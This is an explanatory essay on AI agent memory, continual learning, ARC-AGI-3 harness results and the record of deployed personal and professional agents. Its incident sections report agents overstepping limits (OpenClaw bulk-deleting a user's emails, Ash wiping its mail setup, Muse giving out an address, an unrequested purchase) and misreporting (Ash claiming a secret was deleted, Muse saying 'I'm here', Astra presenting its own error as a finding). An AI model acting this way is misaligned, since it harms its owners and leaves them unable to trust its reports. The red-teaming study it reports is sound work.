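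Agents also have to recognize which parts of an experience still apply. In half of the games, the characters or layout changed between plays while the rules stayed the same. Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per play under these conditions, compared with 4.1 when it repeated an identical game. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell more, from 4.9 points to 2.2. Some agents remembered the position of a successful choice on a menu and picked the same position after the menu had changed. An agent could make the same mistake when an expense form gets a new layout.

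### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests the learning of new skills more directly. It is a set of small video games from ARC Prize, the foundation that François Chollet co-founded. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal, and so has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

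The score rewards learning with little trial and error. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, if people need h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is basically

(h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

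ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize dropped any game that fewer people finished. The number h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

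When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's September results as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness.

The standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Two settings lower, at "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Because a large gap remains at "none", preserved reasoning may not explain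 the whole difference, and compaction could account for a good part of it.

With the adapter and at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It developed a compact notation for the games and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

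ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most situations people deal with. The test also provides little evidence of whether a skill lasts, because Astra has to retain what it learns from one level to the next, but nobody retests it a month later.

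### The model or the harness

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts Astra's higher score because the same model scored 62.7% with one piece of software around it and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize also says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, in which the model must decide for itself what to write down.

OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, as it does in its own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

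A high score can come from the harness rather than the model. ARC Prize built a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, which involves no learning. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had built in strategies that suited some games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

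OpenAI's settings pass Chollet's test because they contain nothing about the games. Putting the two models' scores together helps to separate the contributions:

| Model at its highest reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harder private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The comparison is rough because the games differ and OpenAI ran its own version of the improved harness, but changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness. The skill can't have come from the harness, or Sol would have done nearly as well as Astra. The harness let Astra keep using what it had already worked out. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also play badly, so the adapter seems closer than the standard harness to the conditions the human testers had.

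Adding memory to a weaker model doesn't have the same effect. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an adapted OpenClaw harness, with memory and tools for running code, at 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. ARC Prize doesn't treat scores on that list as evidence of progress toward AGI.

It is therefore fair to say that Astra can learn these games but needs a suitable harness to show it. For personal agents, the lower score may be more informative than it first appears, because an OpenClaw agent that starts a new session has its selected notes but not the reasoning that led to them, much like a model in the standard harness. Preserving reasoning within a two-hour job is also quite different from preserving it over months.

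### Otto's notebook

Bauschard's point that people rely on notebooks too has a well-known precedent in philosophy, Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere to record anything important.

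Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does the same job for him that memory does for her, and it shouldn't matter whether the information is inside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because of four features, so they don't count every book a person owns. An agent's memory has some of these features more fully than others.

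- **Otto uses it constantly.** He rarely acts on something the notebook covers without consulting it. OpenClaw meets this condition for MEMORY.md but not reliably for older notes, which the model may never search.
- **The information is easy to get.** A short file that is already in the context window passes easily. An agent that needs three minutes to search a large archive is more like someone visiting a library.
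- **Otto trusts it automatically.** Mishra and Mishra's agents fail here, since they often didn't act on the latest value even when they had it. Newer models may do better. But a personal agent shouldn't trust every note, because a note can be outdated or contain text that an attacker planted.
- **He consciously endorsed the information in the past.** Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this condition was necessary. It is hard to apply to a system that may not be conscious. If endorsement only means that the agent accepted the information and wrote it down, many of its notes pass, while planted text and a file that Nadia edited herself don't.

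So a short, current memory file that the agent wrote itself is a fairly good match for Otto's notebook, but a big archive of old notes is a poor one. Many philosophers reject the argument even for Otto. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, for example, object that being closely connected to a thinking system doesn't make something part of that system.

We don't have to settle this to evaluate an agent. The folder matters when we ask whether Nadia's agent knows her budget, just as the notebook matters when someone asks Otto for directions. But the folder is not evidence that Astra has a memory of its own.

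The argument also mainly concerns facts. Otto can look up an address, but he would struggle to learn the saxophone from a notebook.

### Continual learning in notes and in weights

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used an example about saxophone lessons to explain why he thought AGI was further off than many people in AI expected. A student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play well straight away. This won't work, however good the notes are, because playing takes practice that changes the player. Patel thinks much of people's value at work comes from this kind of gradual improvement, which they often couldn't put into words.

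Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also lists continual learning among the things AGI still requires. His point is that a released model doesn't keep learning from the world the way a person does. *TFGN* (2026) reports that several leading labs see the difficulty of learning new things without forgetting old ones as the main obstacle to systems that can work independently for long periods. Companies do keep training their flagship models on new data, but updating a model for everyone is different from having an agent learn Nadia's job by doing it.

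*Continual Learning Exam* describes both kinds of learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the harness has stored, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. An agent that learns through notes changes only s, while training on new experience changes θ. So notes can count as learning here, as they can for Chollet, but only if the improvement lasts and the agent keeps its useful earlier abilities.

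Changing a model's weights to teach it a new task can damage its performance on an old one, because the same weights support many abilities. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. One measure of it is backward transfer. For each earlier task, researchers subtract the accuracy right after training on it from the accuracy at the end of the whole sequence, then average the differences. A negative result means that the system has forgotten something.

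*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compares eight methods, mostly with one small model, Qwen3-8B. Its first experiment trains the model on using tools, then on questions about finance, then on biology. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, produced a gain of almost 40% in finance but lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. Rewriting instructions can therefore cause forgetting too, because a rewrite that suits the new task may remove what helped with the old one. A method that changes the weights while pulling the model toward its own earlier answers ended at or above its starting level on all three subjects.

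That method did badly when facts changed. In a test based on monthly copies of Wikipedia, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. No method was best on every test. A form of reinforcement learning handled the changes better without doing worse on unchanged facts, but it did poorly at predicting share prices, where the feedback was noisy.

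Knowledge in the weights can also be hard to use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained small Qwen models on twenty facts, one after another. The models could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it. Training on varied examples worked better than repeating the same wording. A model that seemed to have forgotten a fact sometimes still showed a trace of it in the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. A dated line in a file is a better place for Nadia's budget, since she can read, correct and delete it.

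Updating a model's weights is more useful for learning skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a test in which an agent uses a copy of Gmail to do jobs where each step depends on earlier ones, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a particular email. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a written playbook raised its success rate on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model couldn't complete any job longer than one step before training. After training its weights on successful examples from a stronger agent, it completed 40% of three-step jobs, 20% of five-step jobs and 6.7% of ten-step jobs.

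The smaller model was copying a better agent, so this doesn't show that it could have taught itself. *CLaaS* (2026) goes further by updating a model's weights with feedback from its own work after deployment, and mentions a related project that learns from conversations in OpenClaw. Research software can therefore update a model's weights from everyday use. But the forgetting experiments used models far smaller than Astra, and the clearest gains from notes came over five or ten plays of a game. Neither is much like learning one person's affairs over a year.

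## What deployed personal agents have done

Controlled tests measure how often personal agents succeed, but they leave out much of what makes the job hard, such as a cluttered inbox, an expired login or an owner who isn't sure what they want. Agents in real use face all of these problems, but hardly anyone tracks their success rate. A few researchers have studied OpenClaw agents systematically. The public evidence on Muse and Dots is mostly reviews and individual stories.

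### What OpenClaw's users report

For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names. They used a language model to find first-hand accounts and label each one with what the writer cared about, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts. Human coders who checked a sample of 400 largely agreed with the labels, though they could see the model's answers as they worked.

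The writers got what they wanted in 54.6% of the posts. The rate was 77.3% when they cared mainly about having the agent pursue their goals by itself, but 46.9% when they cared about dependability, 47.9% for cost and 44.4% for control over what the agent could access. Of the 18 parts of an agent in the study, planning had the highest rate, at 81.3%, though only 493 posts were about it. Tracking what the agent consumed had the lowest, at 35.3%.

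These users were fairly happy with what their agents could do but much less happy about having to rely on them. Some failures were easy to miss. One user warned that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", meaning they deliver an empty placeholder instead of finished work. Another found they had been paying for 48 heartbeats a day that only checked whether anything was scheduled.

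The study counts posts, so these percentages aren't success rates, and one user who posts often can be counted many times. Someone whose agent renews their library books every week has little reason to post about it on Reddit, and users can't report failures they haven't noticed.

Disappointed users often kept their agent but switched models or gave it easier work. One person who had helped others fix their agents observed that the setups that lasted belonged to people who could explain their agent's job in one sentence. If that is typical, the agents that lasted longest did narrow jobs, even though their models could do much more.

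### Six agents and twenty researchers

Reddit posts can't show what an agent did while its owner was away. Researchers at the Bau Lab and elsewhere watched six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and reported the results in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Each agent had its own email account and a virtual machine on which it could run any command. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

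They often succeeded. One researcher told an agent named Ash a secret and asked it to delete the email that contained it. She wasn't Ash's owner, and Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing and twice approved what Ash called the nuclear option, and Ash then wiped its own email setup. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. He then had to reinstall Ash's email.

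Another agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number that appeared in an email, then sent the stranger the whole email, including the number. The agents resisted some other attempts, such as a request to help fake an email's sender. Their general weakness was judging whose instructions to follow. Ma and colleagues cite a related finding, based on 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, that each of its layers enforced trust separately instead of following one policy.

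Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. They didn't try to estimate how often the failures happen, and a test with twenty people trying to break an agent would give a poor estimate for ordinary use.

The agents in the study also showed little initiative. They could have written their next steps into their heartbeat checklists and continued half an hour later, but they very rarely did this without instructions. People started most of the agents' work, and even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, readily went back to asking for detailed directions. Bugs that stopped many scheduled tasks from running may be part of the reason, but the researchers didn't see such unprompted work after they had fixed the setup either. For these two models, a heartbeat was not enough to produce self-directed work, though newer models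 may do better.

Claims about agents' independence also need checking. Bau Lab's website says its agents set up their own email without being told how. The paper says this took significant human help, and that the researchers often had to bring in separate coding agents to repair things. It describes one agent that got an email service running by itself after hours of working through wrong assumptions, but calls reliable self-configuration the exception.

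### Errands with an answer key

Measuring how often agents succeed requires choosing the errands in advance and checking every result. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated world for *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, so the study isn't a record of real use. The invented businesses had websites, inboxes and phone lines, and a simulated user answered the agent's questions. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the agents compared.

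Each system faced 104 errands and 60 traps, each run three times. In one kind of trap, the user asks the agent to "see what Dana thinks" of a draft but hasn't approved it, so the agent should check with the user before sending anything. In matched cases the user has approved the draft, so an agent that plays safe by never acting fails.

| System | Errands completed | Traps passed | Acted when it should |
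|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |

OpenClaw scored low partly because it had fewer tools than Fo and a clumsier way to reach the user's contacts. The three models with basic instructions had the same tools as Fo. Wajo also designed both the test and Fo, the winner, so the gap between Fo's and OpenClaw's scores probably isn't a reliable measure of how the two compare.

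Comparing Fo with and without its guardrails is more informative. Fo chose to send much the same unwanted emails either way, but with the guardrails on, the emails were held back and Fo asked the user, who could refuse. The guardrails made the deployed agent safer without improving the model's judgment. Without them, Fo's harness mostly added persistence and care, such as setting a reminder to follow up, or stopping at checkout when shipping pushed the total over budget. The models with basic instructions tended to pay and mention the extra cost afterwards.

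### Reviewers' trials of Muse and Dots

People downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. CNA reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. These figures measure demand, but they count someone who gave up after one failed task the same as someone who uses Muse every day. OpenClaw had 370,000 GitHub stars by August, which is even weaker evidence of use because people can star a project without installing it.

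Personal errands also seem to be a small part of agent use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic in which most agent activity was software engineering. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that use of OpenAI's Codex, which began as a coding agent, grew sharply in the first half of the year but remained much less widespread than use of ChatGPT.

In reviews, personal agents did best at finding things in email. According to TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Muse found a publicist's message that the reviewer had missed. Muse's first draft of a reply promised a meeting the reviewer didn't want, so he corrected it before telling Muse to send it. In Exame's *Uma semana com os dots* (2026), a Dot sorted a reporter's inbox and left only the final deletion to the reporter. It also built a calendar of company earnings and product launches, but the reporter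 had to check the dates before using them.

Muse also passed an informal version of the test that Nadia's agent failed. The TechRadar reviewer had pasted in a summary of himself from Google's Gemini, which included a trip to Portugal. Muse pointed out that a recent email mentioned Italy instead, and he confirmed that Italy was right. This is only one case, but it shows that a deployed agent can use real correspondence to catch an outdated fact.

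Recurring searches worked after some correction. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) had Muse search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first list was poor, so he asked for only fixed-price items in excellent condition or new in the box, with the newest listings first. After that, the search "worked perfectly" and saved him about half an hour a night.

Errands on other companies' websites went worse. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) summarizes another writer's trial:

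- Muse couldn't complete a school sign-up form because a Google login blocked it.
- It couldn't renew a Girl Scouts membership because the payment page timed out.
- It couldn't book a medical checkup because it got stuck at insurance verification, after it had collected part of the writer's Social Security number.
- It couldn't organize a birthday party at a trampoline park, which depended heavily on human judgment.

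Of these failures, the birthday party is probably the most relevant to whether the agent is close to AGI. The others mostly show that websites are built to keep automated visitors out. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* similarly attributed Muse's struggles with three basic errands in its launch week to logins and checkout rather than the AI's reasoning. Amazon has since blocked Muse from its store, according to The Week's *Muse*. Earlier, in July 2025, Timothy B. Lee had ChatGPT agent shop for groceries. It correctly read 15 of the 16 items on his list before a security check stopped it at the store's login page.

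Other reviewers had better results. The Week quotes Eli Tan of The New York Times, who had Muse order groceries and call his dental insurer. Muse gave his member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and transferred him to the representative. Tan had given it access to his bank accounts, but it still checked with him before buying anything.

None of these trials gives a numerical success rate. Xataka's *Pedir las cosas antes de dormir y encontrarlas hechas al despertar* calls a Dot's success rate very high after nearly a week of use, but gives no counts. Reviewers choose their own errands, and most write after a few days, which is too soon to tell whether months of memory improve an agent.

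The companies' own stories are even weaker evidence. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports OpenAI's example of a Dot that noticed a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. Xataka's *Mi Dot es básicamente una extensión de mí* reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said his Dot found $500 a year in unnecessary recurring costs and dealt with customer service to save the money. Both stories are plausible, but OpenAI picked the first from an unknown number of trials, and the second comes from an OpenAI employee. Dots stumbled a few times in OpenAI's live demonstration, where the company couldn't select the results afterwards.

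### Deleted emails and an unexpected buyer

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting emails in bulk anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

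Yue said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her explanation fits how compaction works. But she also said she might have missed an instruction when she tried to delete all those telling the agent to be proactive, so compaction may not be the whole cause.

The evidence is her own posts and screenshots, and retellings differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says it tried to delete them. By September, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described the loss of files from her Mac.

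A case involving Muse is better documented. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. A buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard, and Muse agreed on a price and gave him Robb's home address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes. Both men gave their accounts to the Guardian, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes its report.

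Muse may have stayed within its formal permissions. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and chosen "always allow" when he connected his Marketplace profile, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, which relays an Associated Press report. He expected Muse to ask before it accepted an offer or shared personal details. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points out that someone who lets an agent run a conversation hasn't approved every decision it makes. Axios reports that Meta's executives also considered the opposite problem, that people who have to approve every small step start approving without reading.

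Muse told a waiting stranger that Robb was home. Its permissions don't explain this, because a competent human assistant with the same permissions wouldn't have said it without checking. Muse also offered another buyer a price $100 below Robb's minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.

Stories like these show that a behavior occurs, but not how common it is. If three million people each gave Muse one errand a day, and one errand in a million went wrong in a newsworthy way, there would be about three such stories a day, even though these failures were very rare. But if Nadia's agent overlooked a cheaper hotel, nobody would write about it, and she might never find out. So the public record probably exaggerates how often agents do something alarming and understates how often they do a mediocre job.

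### Bill Nguyen's assistant

In April 2026, Semafor reported that Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur who has sold several companies to Apple, had opened a package containing a powerful computer he hadn't ordered. He believed his AI assistant had bought it, probably so that he would train a model.

Nguyen's assistant writes his daily agenda, emails people for him and gives parenting advice after listening to his conversations with his children. It once arranged a meeting with a prominent expert without Nguyen's knowledge, and the expert apparently didn't know that the invitation came from an AI. After Nguyen and one of his sons discussed the war in Iran, without being asked, it planned a museum trip that connected current events with the ancient history the boy likes.

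Nguyen's assistant showed far more initiative than the Bau Lab's agents, but he had set it up to do so. He told it to be him rather than to help him. He gave it his Slack messages, calendars, call logs, location history and recordings of his voice, and accepted the risk that something would go badly wrong. When the assistant bought a computer without asking, it may have been making a reasonable guess at what he would want, so the purchase isn't clear evidence that it had a goal of its own.

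The assistant also runs several companies' models repeatedly, sometimes in parallel, and checks their work against one another. Nguyen pays for every token and wouldn't say how much, though Semafor describes users like him as spending tens of thousands of dollars. If his account is right, existing models can do noticeably more when someone pays for many attempts and removes most of the limits, so the gain would come from the harness and the budget rather than a new model.

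Nearly all of this rests on what Nguyen says. Semafor's reporter believed him because his account was detailed, but the article doesn't describe an independent check of the assistant's records. Nguyen had met the reporter to pitch his startup, whose voice technology the assistant uses. Because he mentions few failures, we can't tell whether the museum trip was a typical suggestion or an unusually good one.

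### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Most of the agents on it were OpenClaw agents. Within days, posts had announced a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed whether agents were conscious and declared humanity obsolete. Some observers took this as a sign that the agents had developed their own goals and society.

Most of the forum was less dramatic. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from its first 12 days. Common topics included cryptocurrency, memory files, self-introductions, consciousness and how to get upvotes. About two-thirds of the posts were neutral in tone, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts. Some posts contained what looked like passwords and access keys, which anyone could read.

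The agents mostly didn't hold conversations. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the interaction about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found little sustained exchange, although the network's overall structure resembled that of a human network, with short chains of contacts linking the agents.

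It is also unclear how much of Moltbook the agents wrote by themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. But Li reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 per account, and that journalists found a flaw that let people post as any agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says it didn't verify that the accounts it studied were non-human.

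Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat runs should do so at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should be irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those gaps. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a CoV below 0.2. One with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 9, 0.5 and 10 hours has the same average gap but a CoV above 1. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second, with the rest in between.

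These percentages are rough. Shapira and colleagues found that, in the same weeks, OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run, which would make an agent that nobody was prompting look irregular. A person's script that posts on the hour would also be misclassified, as autonomous. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular, which Li takes to mean that people were reconnecting them by hand. But Li contradicts this elsewhere in the paper, explaining that regular agents surged over the next few days because they needed no manual reconnection and came back before the human operators did.

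Li traced six themes that had spread widely on Moltbook, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One of the six, agents' affectionate talk of "my human", came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Four accounts, probably controlled by the same person or group, posted roughly a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on one day.

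Even a post that an agent wrote during a heartbeat, with nobody watching, is weak evidence of an independent goal. The owner chose the text of SOUL.md, the forum's instructions suggested topics, and the model had learned from much human writing about robots that become conscious and rebel. An agent with its own goal should pursue it over time and in different settings, even when that means giving something up, and a single post can't show that. Of the agents that looked autonomous in Li's first observation window, 75.4% did not post in the later one.

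The Bau Lab's records show how a Moltbook post could mislead. The day after Ash wiped its email, it posted a long account of the incident. Its owner had asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash presented the incident as proof that it could refuse harmful requests, even from authority figures. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Anyone reading the forum without knowing about the owner's request might have concluded that agents were defending their principles and policing one another.

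## Records of agents doing professional work

Companies and researchers also give agents professional work, such as writing software, designing charts and drafting research papers. Most of these aren't personal agents, but they run on the same kinds of models, and their work usually goes to someone who can judge its quality. Records of this work are therefore a better guide to how well agents work than most reviews of Muse or Dots.

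### OpenAI's researchers and their coding agents

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its researchers' coding agents completed a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates for particular activities varied widely:

| Activity | Estimated success without help |
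|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

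OpenAI had described its method in September. An AI system that it calls an agentic classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Ramez Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

The September figures left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

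An AI judge can also score work too high. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt paid freelance projects such as floor plans and animations, and people compare the results with a professional's. When researchers tried AI judges instead, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They had trouble inspecting the files in professional software. This probably matters less at OpenAI, where a log can show whether a training run crashed, but a classifier could still pass bad code just because the code runs.

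Part of the rise since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 80% on monitoring jobs and 25% on coding jobs, the overall rate would still rise from 36% to about 53% if monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the work. Changes in tasks could also have hidden some improvement, because OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which would lower the success rate.

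OpenAI also said in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, unless the goal allows for frequent failure or human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

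The researchers still value their agents highly. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. But the researchers give the agents less credit for ideas. Pretraining researchers said people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

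### Epoch AI grades its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

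*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the results of a second round in November, which Epoch again graded by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor would at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that the AI saves 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In October, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

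Some of these mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In November's research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

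The finding that no model met the standard on any task slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch had dropped a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task. Eleven tasks at one organization are also a small sample, and its employees may well be more skilled than the median skilled adult in Morris and colleagues' definition of "Competent AGI". The results are still evidence that the models have not reached that level.

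### Mollick's trials and "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, had early access to Fable 5.2 and described his tests of it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He wanted to know whether it was AGI, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

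Mollick told Fable to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success.

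Fable then asked to start sending requests for public records, but Mollick had it make a demo instead of launching the business because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. He would have been impressed by the plan if his MBA students had written it, and thought he could seriously attempt the business with a few hours of human work a week. But he ended the trial just when months of continuous operation would have started to matter, so it shows only that Fable can plan a business.

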